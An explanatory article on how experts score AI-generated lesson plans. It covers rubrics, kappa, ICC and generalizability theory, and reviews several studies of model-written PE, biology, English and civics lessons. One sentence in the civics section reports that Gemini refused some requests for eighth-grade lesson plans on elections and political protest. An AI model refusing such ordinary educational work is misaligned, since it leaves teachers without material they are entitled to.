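# Expert rubric-based evaluation of AI-generated lesson content

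## What a lesson rubric measures and how agreement between raters is calculated

Researchers usually judge AI-generated lesson material through expert rubric-based evaluation. A large language model (a program that produces text in answer to a written request) generates a lesson plan, slide deck or quiz. Teachers, teacher educators or subject specialists, called raters, then score it on qualities such as scientific accuracy or fit to the age group. These qualities, called criteria, and the rating scale make up the rubric.

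Most of the theory of rubric scoring comes from marking student work in schools and universities. It carries over to lessons, with the complication that a lesson plan is only a document, while people mostly want to know what would happen if a teacher taught from it. When a marker scores a student's essay, the essay is itself the performance being judged.

### The parts of a rubric

Studies differ in whether raters score a single plan with objectives, activities and timings, a set of slides, a quiz, or a whole unit lasting several weeks. The EQuIP rubric, which US reviewers use to judge science materials against the Next Generation Science Standards, covers both lessons and units. The choice of material limits which criteria raters can apply. They can check a quiz item by item for wrong answers, but they need a unit to see whether ideas build from one lesson to the next. The choice also affects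 how much evidence a study has. Lessons in the same unit share a topic, often a prompt, and quite possibly the same mistakes, so eighty lessons from ten units provide less independent evidence than eighty unrelated lessons.

A rubric has criteria, a scale and, ideally, a description of what work at each level looks like. For a criterion about checking pupils' understanding, the lowest level might read "the plan has no point at which the teacher finds out what pupils have understood", and the highest "each stage has a question, the answers to expect, and a next step for pupils who get it wrong". If the scale offers only "poor", "fair" and "good", raters have to decide for themselves what each word means. Strictly speaking, a scale without descriptions is a rating scale, though researchers often call both rubrics.

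In *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (2026), a study of 25 teachers at a summer workshop, the teachers reported that they rarely write rubrics from scratch, partly because they lack time and partly because clear distinctions between levels are hard to define. They were describing rubrics for pupils' work, but the levels are probably at least as hard to define for lesson plans.

A rubric also needs a rule for combining the scores. Western Michigan University's *Rubrics 101* describes the common rule, which is to score each criterion separately and add up the points. Adding lets high scores on some criteria offset a low score on another. A plan with 4 for structure, 4 for activities, 4 for assessment and 1 for accuracy has a high average, 3.25 out of 4, even though it teaches something false. The same plan fails under a rule that no criterion may score below 2. Giving every criterion equal weight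 is also a decision, and *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments* (Crooks, Kane and Cohen, 1996) lists badly chosen weights among the things that can undermine a score.

### Separate scores, a single score and the halo effect

An analytic rubric has a separate score for each criterion, while a holistic rubric has a single scale for the whole piece. Crooks and colleagues warn that scoring can be too analytic or too holistic. In a student's critique of a research article, for example, separate marks for the number of strengths and weaknesses found, and for grammar and spelling, may under-reward a student who picked out the few points that mattered and argued them forcefully. They also warn that a single grade for a large project wastes information, because it doesn't show what was weak.

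Lesson plans have the same problem. The objectives, activity and final quiz may each deserve a good score even though the quiz tests something the activity never taught. Unless the rubric has a criterion for this mismatch, only a rater who judges the plan as a whole will mark it down. For research on AI material, analytic scoring is still more useful than a single overall score, because someone can act on "weak at adapting tasks for different pupils" but not on "2.8 out of 4". Raters can also give an overall score with almost no extra work, and a gap between it and the sum of the criterion scores suggests that the criteria have missed something.

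Separate scores are useful only if raters judge the criteria separately. The halo effect is the tendency for one impression to influence every judgement about the same thing. For example, a rater who likes a plan's clear layout might give it 4 for clarity, then 4 for accuracy, differentiation and assessment without properly considering them. When raters score this way, ten criteria provide about as much information as one.

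A halo effect is hard to prove from the scores alone. It makes criterion scores rise and fall together, but so does real quality, since a plan that is good in one respect is often good in others. A cleaner test is to change one feature of a plan, such as by adding a factual error to a polished one, and check whether only the matching score changes. Researchers can also reduce the risk of a halo effect by having raters score every lesson on one criterion before starting the next, or by having one group rate accuracy and another rate teaching quality.

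Ratings of AI-written lessons seem prone to halo effects, because a language model can produce fluent, tidily formatted text whether or not the content is sound. The nearest evidence is about language models as raters. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how education researchers label data, reports that language models used as judges show a "beauty bias" towards technical formatting and an "authority bias" towards text with citations. This does not establish that teachers have the same biases when they rate lesson plans. If they do, agreement statistics will not reveal it, because two raters swayed by the same layout will agree more often.

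### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of lessons to which two raters give the same score. Say they judge 100 lessons as "meets" or "does not meet" the standard. Both say "meets" for 85 and both say "does not meet" for 5. They split on the other 10, with each rater the more lenient one in 5 cases. Observed agreement is

$$P_o = \frac{85 + 5}{100} = 0.90$$

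*Beyond kappa* (1999), a review of agreement measures, calls it inadequate to rely on this figure alone, because some matches happen by chance. Each rater here says "meets" for 90% of lessons. If both gave their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both say "meets" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of lessons and both say "does not meet" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement, $P_e$, is therefore 0.82. In general, $P_e$ is the product of the two raters' shares for each category, summed over all categories.

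Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that agreement beyond chance could have been:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If the ten disagreements stay the same but the 90 agreed lessons are divided evenly into 45 passes and 45 failures, each rater passes half the lessons, chance agreement drops to 0.50, and kappa rises to 0.80.

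| Both "meets" | Both "does not meet" | Split | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

The bottom row is an extreme case in which the raters never agree on a failure. Kappa is slightly below zero, although the two still match on nine lessons out of ten. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also gets a negative kappa from a table in which all the agreement is in one cell. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the general pattern, in which correcting for large chance agreement can turn high observed agreement into a low kappa. *QADI as a New Method and Alternative to Kappa for Accuracy Assessment* quotes this as their "first paradox".

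The arithmetic is easier to see with kappa in another form, as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - P_o}{1 - P_e}$$

In a set of mostly good lessons, two raters would disagree by chance on only 18 lessons in 100, so ten actual disagreements are more than half the number expected by chance. In a set split evenly between good and bad lessons, they would disagree by chance on 50, and ten is a fifth of that.

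The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which lessons are bad. Each rater failed ten lessons in the mostly good pile, but they both failed only five of the same ones. The 90% agreement rate hides this problem from anyone relying on the raters to catch bad lessons. The disagreement matters much less to someone who only wants to know roughly what share of the lessons is acceptable, since both raters put it at 90%. This situation is common with AI material, because a model that writes mostly competent lessons will produce a similarly lopsided pile. A practical solution is to publish the full table of counts next to kappa, so that readers can see whether the disagreement matters for their purpose.

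### What counts as good agreement

Researchers commonly describe kappa values in words. For example, *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025) describes a kappa of 0.72 as "substantial agreement". Two coders with tutoring experience had trained together on sample lessons, then independently scored AI-generated lessons for tutors on 17 codes.

The word comes from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Other scales use different words for the same numbers. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents the Landis and Koch scale alongside a version by Douglas Altman, in which 0.72 is "good". *Medical Diagnostic Tests* rates 0.72 as only "moderate" and the lopsided pile's 0.44, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale,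 as weak. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of surgeons reading scans, uses the Landis and Koch labels but states that the categories are arbitrary.

The label adds no information to the kappa value, and whether a value is good enough depends on how the ratings will be used and how much interpretation the task involves. Thomas and colleagues note that a well-established protocol for observing students' behaviour and emotions certifies its observers at a kappa of 0.6, while tasks with little room for interpretation, such as counting the words a student spoke, should do better. A lesson rubric usually contains both kinds of task. Judging whether a plan states its objective takes little interpretation, but judging whether its questions would make pupils think takes much more. A single kappa pooled over both criteria doesn't show how well raters agreed on either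 one.

Labels also don't show the uncertainty that comes from rating a limited number of lessons. For 100 lessons, a fairly large sample for this kind of study, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.73 around the kappa of 0.44. That range extends from "slight" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale.

### Weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation

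Most lesson rubrics have more than two levels, so raters can disagree by different amounts. Scores of 3 and 4 are closer than scores of 1 and 4, but unweighted kappa counts both pairs as equal disagreements. Some studies instead report the share of scores that fall within one point of each other, which can greatly overstate agreement. If both raters use only 3 and 4 on a four-point scale, their scores will always be within one point.

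Weighted kappa builds the size of the disagreement into the formula:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of lessons that one rater puts at level $i$ and the other at level $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected there by chance. The weight $w_{ij}$ is zero when the levels match and grows with the distance between them. Linear weights use the distance itself, and quadratic weights use its square.

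The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. Suppose two raters score 100 lessons on a three-point scale. Each gives 15 lessons a 1, 50 lessons a 2 and 35 lessons a 3, and they agree on 80 lessons. Unweighted kappa is 0.67 regardless of how far apart their scores are on the other 20. With quadratic weights, kappa is 0.78 if all 20 disagreements are one level apart and 0.13 if all 20 are between 1 and 3. Linear weights give 0.72 and 0.44 in the same two cases. Readers therefore need to know which weights a paper used to interpret its weighted kappa.

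For numerical scores, such as a total out of 40, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between lessons:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{lessons}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{lessons}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The $\sigma^2$ terms are variances. The rater variance reflects how much raters differ in overall harshness, and the error variance covers everything else, including a rater's day-to-day inconsistency and personal preferences about particular lessons. With variances of 0.5 for lessons, 0.2 for raters and 0.3 for error, the ICC is 0.50.

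The ICC of 0.50 is for absolute agreement by a single rater. Some researchers drop the rater term, which gives an ICC for consistency, here 0.63. This is reasonable if every rater scores every lesson and the only question is which lessons are better, because a uniformly harsh rater does not change the ranking. But if one rater scores the AI lessons and another scores the comparison lessons, the rater term is needed, since any difference in harshness would look like a difference in quality. Averaging over several raters also raises the ICC, because it divides the rater and error variances by the number of raters. With four raters, the 0.50 becomes 0.80. The first number applies to a single teacher's score and the second to the mean of four, and papers do not always make clear which one they report.

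Like kappa, the ICC falls when the lessons are much alike. If the variance between lessons in this example were 0.1, the single-rater ICC would be 0.17, even if the raters behaved as before. Cook and Hatala (2016) note in *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators, that reliability is typically lower in more homogeneous groups of students. A low ICC for twenty lessons from one model and one prompt may mean that the raters were careless or that the lessons differed little.

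### Agreement is not validity

None of these coefficients shows that the raters are right. Thomas and colleagues give the example of coders who take "student engagement" to mean raising a hand. These coders will agree closely, but they will all miss the pupil who is quietly absorbed. Similarly, if all the raters of a lesson plan believe that a good lesson must include group work, they will all mark down a well-designed lesson based on explanation and practice.

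Efforts to raise agreement can make a rubric worse. Crooks and colleagues warn that more objective scoring criteria will often narrow what gets scored. For example, if raters disagree about whether "the questions probe pupils' understanding", the researcher can replace that criterion with "the plan contains at least three questions". Kappa will go up, but the criterion will no longer measure the quality of the questions.

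Agreement also depends on whether it is calculated before or after the raters discuss their differences. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a project in which two experts judged whether texts were factually consistent. Kappa, in a version that also handles more than two raters, was 0.486 for their independent judgements and 0.851 after they discussed the cases on which they differed. Only the first figure indicates how closely a new pair of experts would agree on their own, because the second measures how well the discussion resolved disagreements. The discussion may well have produced better labels, however.

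Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of scores for a proposed use, according to the US professional testing standards (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). A rubric can therefore be valid only for a particular interpretation and use. The same scores may work well for deciding which drafts need editing but be nearly useless for predicting what pupils will learn.

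### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane, a measurement theorist who co-wrote the 1996 paper on threats to validity, developed a way to check such claims piece by piece. Anyone who acts on a score makes a series of inferences, usually without noticing, and any of them can be wrong. Cook and Hatala list four: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Kane had tests of people in mind; for AI-generated lessons, the inferences start from the text the model wrote rather than from a person's performance.

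The leaders of a group of schools might read that four teachers rated 20 AI-written science lessons at an average of 3.4 out of 4, and consider giving the model to all their staff.

To accept the 3.4, they must assume that the scores capture what is good and bad in those 20 documents, which is called the scoring inference. The evidence for it comes from how the researchers wrote and tested the criteria, whom they chose as raters and how they trained them. If a document contains a physics error that no rater knew enough to spot, the inference fails, however closely the four teachers agreed.

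The leaders also assume that other lessons from the model, scored by other teachers, would get similar scores. This generalization requires a sensible sample of topics and year groups, enough lessons, and agreement between raters, which kappa and the ICC measure. It covers only lessons that the study could equally well have sampled. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, distinguishes the tasks that an assessment might reasonably have included from the wider domain that people want to draw conclusions about. For AI lessons, the wider domain includes other subjects, prompts typed by hurried teachers, and next year's model, and a high ICC provides no evidence about any of these.

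Extrapolation, the step from paper to classroom, requires that plans with higher scores also work better when taught. Raters cannot establish this by reading more plans. Someone has to watch teachers use the lessons, or measure what pupils learn from them, and check whether the results match the rubric scores. A weaker but easier test is whether plans that have already worked well in classrooms score higher than plans that have not.

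Crooks and colleagues divide the chain into eight links and argue that the weakest one limits the validity of the whole. They add that extra effort on links that are already strong may be wasted or harmful. Cook and Hatala likewise say that plenty of evidence about reliability does not remove the need for other kinds of evidence. Raising kappa from 0.7 to 0.8 without observing any classrooms strengthens the part of the argument that least needs it.

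Even a score that predicts good teaching may not justify a decision. Cook and Hatala compare this to the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The test is reliable and strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it led to needless biopsies and to the treatment of cancers that would often have done no harm. At this last step, the schools need evidence about consequences: how many hours teachers save, how many errors reach pupils, and whether staff stop planning for themselves. The leaders would also need to know how the lessons their teachers already use would score on the same rubric, because a 3.4 is a reason to hesitate if those lessons average 3.6.

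## Physical education experts rate one lesson from each of three AI models

In *A comparison of lessons planned by different publicly available large language models*, Meixner, Tristram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Google Gemini the same prompt, asking for a physical education lesson on the basketball layup, a shot taken on the move from close to the basket. They took one lesson from each model, which is too few to judge how good a model's lessons are in general. Newer models have since replaced all three, but judging those would also take more than one lesson each.

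There is little other evidence of this kind in physical education. A 2026 systematic review, *Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation in sport science?*, found only three physical education studies that evaluated the quality of AI-generated content. In another study, *Augmentation or substitution*, experts rated a language model's answers to students' questions about sport as clear, informative and to the point. Writing a lesson plan is probably harder than answering such questions, since the plan has to suit a particular group, space and amount of time.

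### How the experts scored the layup lessons

In a survey, teaching experts rated the three plans on 28 predefined criteria, using a scale from 1 to 5 on which 3 meant "acceptable". Of the 84 median ratings, one per criterion for each plan, 64 were "acceptable". Meixner and colleagues concluded that the models can write acceptable layup lessons, but that experienced teachers still need to review and refine them. The abstract omits the number of experts, their years of experience, separate scores for each model, and any agreement statistic such as kappa or the ICC.

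The missing agreement statistic matters because experts with very different opinions can produce a median of 3. Ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5 have a median of 3 and a mean of 3.6, while ratings of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 have the same median but a mean of 2.4. The median can also fall near the middle of the scale when half the experts rate a plan very highly and half rate it very poorly.

The researchers compared the models with a Friedman test. For each criterion, this test ranks the three plans by each rater's scores, then checks whether some plans rank higher more consistently than chance would explain. It showed no difference between the models on 26 of the 28 criteria.

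The differences on the other two criteria may be due to chance. If the models' plans were equally good and each test used the usual 5% threshold, 28 tests would produce 1.4 false differences on average. They would produce two or more about 41% of the time, assuming the criteria were independent. The two differences would be more convincing if they remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

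Raters could also write comments. Meixner and colleagues report that in some of these, raters pointed out requirements in the prompt that particular models had disregarded, such as the time available or the number of students. Disregarding these can ruin a lesson in a sports hall. For example, a drill that keeps twelve pupils busy at two baskets leaves most of a class of thirty queuing. The comments are arguably more useful to a teacher than the medians because they identify specific things to check. But one plan per model is not enough to tell whether a model often ignores the class size or did so only this time.

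### Luck in a single output

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt usually produces a different lesson plan each time. With only one plan per model, researchers can't tell how much of the gap between two models' scores comes from a real difference between the models and how much comes from chance variation in their outputs.

Billy Sperlich and Peter Düking, two of the researchers on the layup study, had worked on an earlier project that shows how much this luck can matter. In *Reproducibility and quality of hypertrophy-related training plans*, Havers, Masur and colleagues (2024) evaluated plans for building muscle rather than school lessons. On 15 February 2024, two researchers separately entered the same two prompts into Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4 (accessed through Microsoft Copilot). One prompt was a single sentence, and the other detailed a 25-year-old man's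 training history, equipment, strength and goals. Each model answered each prompt twice, giving eight outputs. Twelve coaches with degrees in sport science and an average of 11 years' experience scored the outputs on 28 criteria, again from 1 to 5.

With the one-sentence prompt, the first outputs from Gemini and GPT-4 did not differ significantly on any criterion. GPT-4's second output scored significantly higher than Gemini's on five criteria, including the choice of exercises and the plan overall. Gemini's second output contained only some general principles of training, not a plan. With the detailed prompt, the two models' first outputs differed significantly on two criteria and their second outputs on none.

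One of those two criteria was the "set endpoint", the instruction for when to stop a set of repetitions. GPT-4's first plan had a median rating of 5 on this criterion and its second had a median of 0, which meant "not applicable". Anyone who ran the detailed prompt only once would have concluded either that GPT-4 was clearly better than Gemini at specifying endpoints or that the two did not differ, depending on which plan they got.

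Havers and colleagues concluded instead that quality was consistent across repeated prompts, because the ratings of repeated outputs were similar on 27 of the 28 criteria. This is hard to accept, because their test also showed no significant difference on any criterion between Gemini's first answer to the short prompt, which was a training plan, and its second, which was not, even though the medians for exercise order were 3.5 and 0. A test that misses a gap that large has little power to detect smaller ones. The correction for multiple comparisons was strict, and the coaches often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was between 0.046 and 0.216.

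Havers and colleagues suggest that the coaches disagreed partly because the science is unsettled, for example on how much training volume is too much. The choice of statistic probably also contributed to the measured disagreement, since Fleiss' kappa, like unweighted Cohen's kappa, doesn't account for the size of a disagreement. Similar caution applies to the 26 criteria on which the layup study found no difference. Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that two plans are equally good, unless the study had enough raters, and they agreed closely enough, to detect one.

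A larger sample provides better evidence on school lessons. Großmann, Koberstein-Schwarz and colleagues (2025), in *Lesson planning with ChatGPT for inquiry-based biology instruction*, generated 60 plans with ChatGPT-4o and scored them on ten criteria, with a kappa of 0.67. The plans were supposed to teach how scientific inquiry works, but many shifted to teaching biological facts. Of the 60 plans, 22 earned less than half the available points and only 5 earned 75% or more.

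Two plans drawn at random from this set would fall on opposite sides of the halfway mark about 47% of the time. A researcher who mistakenly believed they came from different models could often have concluded from the scores that one model was acceptable and the other was not. Some of the spread comes from the assignments, because the plans covered four areas of biology and five kinds of inquiry, such as microscopy and modeling. Repeated answers to one prompt might vary less. But when a study uses a single plan on a single topic, its result can depend on both the topic and the variation between answers to the same prompt. A layup lesson may be easier or harder to plan than one on swimming or gymnastics.

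### How generalizability theory separates lessons from raters

Generalizability theory is a way to work out how much each source of variation contributes to a score. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced it in 1963, mainly for tests of people. It extends the idea behind the ICC to as many sources of variation as a study has. For AI lessons scored by several raters, the main ones are:

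- lessons, because some of a model's plans are better than others;
- raters, because some are harsher than others across the board;
- the interaction between the two, because a rater may like a particular plan more than the other raters do.

If each rater scores each lesson only once, researchers cannot separate the interaction between rater and lesson from random error, so they combine the two into a single residual, like the error variance in the ICC.

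The purpose of the split is to show which source a study needs to sample more heavily. Suppose that every rater scores every lesson from every model, so that differences in harshness do not affect the comparison. The standard error of a model's mean score, which is the typical distance between that mean and the one a very large study would find, is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{lesson}}}{n_{\text{lessons}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{n_{\text{lessons}} \times n_{\text{raters}}}}$$

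The number of raters appears only in the second term, so adding raters reduces the residual but not the chance that the model's one lesson was unusually good or bad.

If the lesson variance were 0.25 and the residual variance 0.50, having 20 raters score one lesson per model would give a squared standard error of 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275, or a standard error of about 0.52. Having two raters score ten lessons per model would also produce 20 ratings per model, but the squared standard error would be 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05, or a standard error of about 0.22.

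| Lessons per model | Raters | Ratings per model | Standard error of the model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.22 |

A thousand raters reading one lesson from a model would leave more error in the estimate of its lesson quality than ten raters reading two. Adding criteria doesn't help either, because all 28 scores would still come from the same lesson.

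The error is even larger when two models are compared, because both means are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is 0.74 with one lesson per model and 20 raters, and 0.32 with ten lessons per model and two raters. In the first design, two models would have to differ by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale before chance became an unlikely explanation, and few competent models are likely to differ by that much.

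Adding raters can make a one-lesson study more misleading. With only one lesson per model, a significance test can't estimate how much a model's lessons vary, so it can only use the disagreement between raters. In the example with 20 raters, the test would use a standard error of 0.22 for the difference between two models, when the true figure is 0.74. It would therefore report a significant difference between two equally good models about 55% of the time, or about 78% with 100 raters. Such a result would usually reflect a real difference between the two lessons, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a difference between the models.

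Because the layup study used only one lesson from each model, the differences on two criteria could easily reflect luck in the outputs. Luck is a harder explanation for the lack of a difference on the other 26, because it would have to cancel out a real gap between the models on criterion after criterion. Three outputs with mostly "acceptable" medians are mild evidence that, for this prompt, neither the model nor the luck of the output mattered very much. The scale and the raters may instead have been too imprecise to detect the differences.

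### When the number of raters matters

When the same people score every model, a rater's general severity cancels out of the comparison between models, as it does in an ICC for consistency. Severity doesn't affect the Friedman test either, because the test uses only each rater's ranking of the plans.

However, the experts' severity doesn't cancel out when the claim is about a model's absolute level, such as "acceptable." A panel of strict experts might have given the same layup lessons a median of 2, and two experts are much more likely than 20 to be unusually strict as a group. A larger panel therefore makes the study's main finding more secure, but only for those three plans.

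Raters can also favor a model's usual style. If one model always fills its lessons with games and another relies on drills, an expert who believes in games will prefer the first model in every lesson, so sampling more lessons will not average out the preference. If such preferences had a variance of 0.20 in the example above, the standard error with ten lessons and two raters would rise from 0.22 to 0.39. Five lessons and four raters would then give a slightly lower standard error of 0.35.

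Researchers have an understandable reason to prefer many raters and few lessons, since it is much easier to find 20 experts who will each read three plans than two who will each read 30. Under the ten-lesson design, each of the two raters has to read ten plans from each of three models and score every plan on 28 criteria, for a total of 840 scores per rater.

But they could sample ten lessons per model with the same 20 experts and the same light workload. Each expert would still read one plan from each model, but each plan would go to only two experts. Differences in severity would still cancel, because every expert would rate every model once. The standard error would be the same 0.22, and preferences for a model's style would average out over 20 people instead of two. The only extra work would be generating 27 more plans, which takes minutes. With only two readers per plan, each plan's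 score would be unreliable, but that matters little if the aim is to compare the models.

Using ten different topics would be even better than running the layup prompt ten times. Repeated runs measure only how much the output varies by chance, while a range of topics also shows whether the result holds outside basketball. Each model should get the same topics, so that a difficult topic doesn't lower only one model's ratings.

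### An English lesson from MagicSchool.ai and ChatGPT

Relying on a single scenario causes similar problems in research on language teaching. *Evaluating AI-Generated Lesson Plans for English Language Teaching* (Navidmoghaddam Gavgani, 2026) compared ChatGPT with MagicSchool.ai, a platform with AI tools for teachers. The scenario was an 80-minute session on air pollution for 18 students in a university preparatory English course. The students were at A2, the second-lowest of the six levels in the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR).

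The rubric drew on four sources. Constructive alignment is the principle that objectives, activities and assessment should match. Bloom's taxonomy sorts learning objectives by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering facts to creating something new. The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR) describes what learners can do at each level, and the Learning Design specification is a formal way to describe the activities, roles and materials in a course. These sources give the criteria a clearer basis than a list the researcher made up, but they don't compensate for a small sample of lessons.

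ChatGPT and MagicSchool.ai both produced workable plans within seconds. Navidmoghaddam Gavgani found that ChatGPT's plans, which divided the work into two sessions, were more coherent and more specific about resources. MagicSchool.ai's output fitted Rosenshine's Principles of Instruction, which include starting with a short review and presenting new material in small steps. Both tools were weak at adapting work for different students, using digital media and allocating time. The abstract does not give the number of plans, the number of raters or any scores.

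Even a ranking based on many plans would have covered only one scenario. ChatGPT might be more coherent in general, or only when the topic is air pollution and the students are near-beginners. If one person did all the scoring, that person's taste in lesson plans could account for the whole difference between the tools. A blind comparison of six social studies plans has the same sampling problem, though it used more than one or two plans.

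The weaknesses the two tools share are more believable than the ranking. Timing is the clearest case, since the physical education experts also complained that models had ignored the time available. Because the two studies had different subjects, scenarios and rubrics, a problem found in both is less likely to be an accident of one output. However, neither study can show how often it happens.

Navidmoghaddam Gavgani also proposes a prompt format called SCOPE, in which the teacher specifies the scenario, context, objectives, pedagogy and extensions. To find out whether SCOPE improves lesson plans, researchers would need to generate many plans with and without it, on a range of topics, and have teachers score them without knowing which ones used it.

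## 310 AI-generated civics lesson plans and the choice of criteria

In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) collected 310 AI-generated civics lesson plans containing 2,230 activities, enough that one unusually good or bad plan could hardly change the totals. They judged most of the plans to be of moderate to low quality and found that few activities called for higher-order thinking or included diverse perspectives. With a sample this large, these results depend more on the choice of criteria than on chance.

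### The prompts and the coders

In August 2024 the four researchers, all at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft Copilot (based on GPT-4, with no version number) for two lesson plans on each of the 53 standards in the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum. One prompt was "Write a lesson plan for" followed by the name of the standard, and the other asked for a "highly interactive" lesson. This should have produced 318 plans, but Gemini refused some requests on subjects such as elections and political protest. All three chatbots now run on newer models.

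The researchers asked ten local history teachers what they would type, and kept the study's prompts short because most of the teachers wrote broad requests. But the teachers' requests quoted in the paper usually gave the grade, and one gave the length of the class period, while the study's prompts gave neither. The plans therefore show what the chatbots produced by default from requests somewhat vaguer than a teacher's.

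All four researchers coded the first 12 plans together. Two of them then coded all 310, the other two checked the codes, and the team settled disagreements in meetings. The paper reports no agreement statistic, so readers can't tell how often two people working alone would have chosen the same code. This matters because about 90% of the activities were placed in just one of two categories, lower-order or higher-order thinking. When the split is that uneven, coders can agree on most activities and still have a low kappa.

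### How to code one activity

The coders assigned each activity to one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy. Trust and colleagues count the first three levels as lower-order thinking and the last three as higher-order.

| Level | What students do | Example from the civics plans | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recall facts and basic concepts | Say what they already know about elections | 1,010 |
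| Understand | Explain ideas | Write a short reflection on checks and balances | 462 |
| Apply | Use information in a new situation | Play an assigned role in a mock protest | 545 |
| Analyze | Draw connections among ideas | Examine how political cartoons portray civic life | 85 |
| Evaluate | Justify a position or decision | Judge from primary sources how far Native Americans influenced US government | 31 |
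| Create | Produce something original | Invent a conflict between federal and state constitutional protections | 98 |

The coders counted teacher presentations as Remember because students only listen to them. They ignored a chatbot's use of a taxonomy verb if the task didn't match the verb.

They also coded each activity on a scale by James Banks, a scholar of multicultural education. At the lowest level, contributions, a lesson briefly mentions notable people or holidays. At the additive level, a lesson includes more material on diverse groups but leaves the usual account of history unchanged. At the transformation level, students study events as excluded groups experienced them, and at the social action level, they act on a social problem. An activity with no specific multicultural content scored zero, even if it used the words "civil rights".

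Suppose a plan includes the activity "In groups, students analyze the 1963 March on Washington by reading a one-page summary and answering questions about who organized it and what they demanded." The verb is "analyze", but the students only explain what they have read, so the Bloom code is Understand. The Banks code is additive, because the activity includes a civil rights event without exploring it from the participants' point of view. If the students instead read accounts by a marcher, an organizer and a hostile senator, then debated whether the march had worked, the codes would be Evaluate and probably transformation.

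Some of the study's codes are debatable. Trust and colleagues coded a debate on a civil rights issue as Apply because the teacher assigned the issue. But debaters have to justify a position, which is how the researchers define Evaluate. If other coders had moved a fifth of the Apply activities to higher-order levels for similar reasons, the higher-order share would have risen from about 10% to 14%, which would not change the general picture.

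Moving the line between lower-order and higher-order skills has a much larger effect. Stanny (2016), in *Reevaluating Bloom's Taxonomy*, counts Apply as a higher-order skill. By that definition, and with the same codes, 34% of the civics activities were higher-order.

### What the percentages depend on

The share of higher-order activities, 10% overall, also varied by chatbot. It was 17% for Gemini (113 of 680) and 6% for Copilot (44 of 775). Part of Gemini's lead came from repetition. Of its 57 Create activities, 15 were the same suggestion, that students invent a hypothetical scenario and analyze it, each in a different plan.

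Most of the higher-order activities were in class, with 140 there and 74 outside it, although Trust and colleagues write that most opportunities for higher-order thinking were in homework and extension activities. The rate was higher outside class, at about 25% compared with 7%. Part of that gap probably comes from a coding rule. When a section listed several options, the coders gave the whole section the highest level among them. Gemini's extension sections often listed several, so they had more chances to reach a high level than a class activity with a single task.

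Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference. Gemini's share of Remember activities fell from 61% to 43%, but its share of Create activities only went from 9% to 8%. This is a weak test of whether teachers can get more demanding lessons by asking for them, because a quiz game can be highly interactive and still require only recall.

On the Banks scale, 94% of activities scored zero. Nearly all of the rest were additive, one reached transformation, and none reached social action. The share is higher when counted by lesson. Klein (2025), in *Why AI May Not Be Ready to Write Your Lesson Plans*, an Education Week article on the same data, reports that between 23% and 27% of each chatbot's lessons had some multicultural content. Trust and Maloy, in their own article for general readers, *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*,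 write that 6% of lessons had such content, but that figure is for activities.

The plans had about seven activities each, so even if every plan had contained exactly one multicultural activity, the share would have been only 14%. The 10% of activities that involved higher-order thinking amount to roughly two for every three plans. That may well be too few, but that depends on how many a single lesson needs. The count also gives a five-minute icebreaker the same weight as a half-hour debate.

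### No human-written plans for comparison

Trust and colleagues' percentages show how far the AI plans fall short of an ideal civics lesson, but not whether the AI plans are worse than what teachers already use, because the study did not code any human-written plans. The chatbots' 10% higher-order activities would be an improvement if teachers' own plans for the same 53 standards had 5%, but a serious loss if they had 30%.

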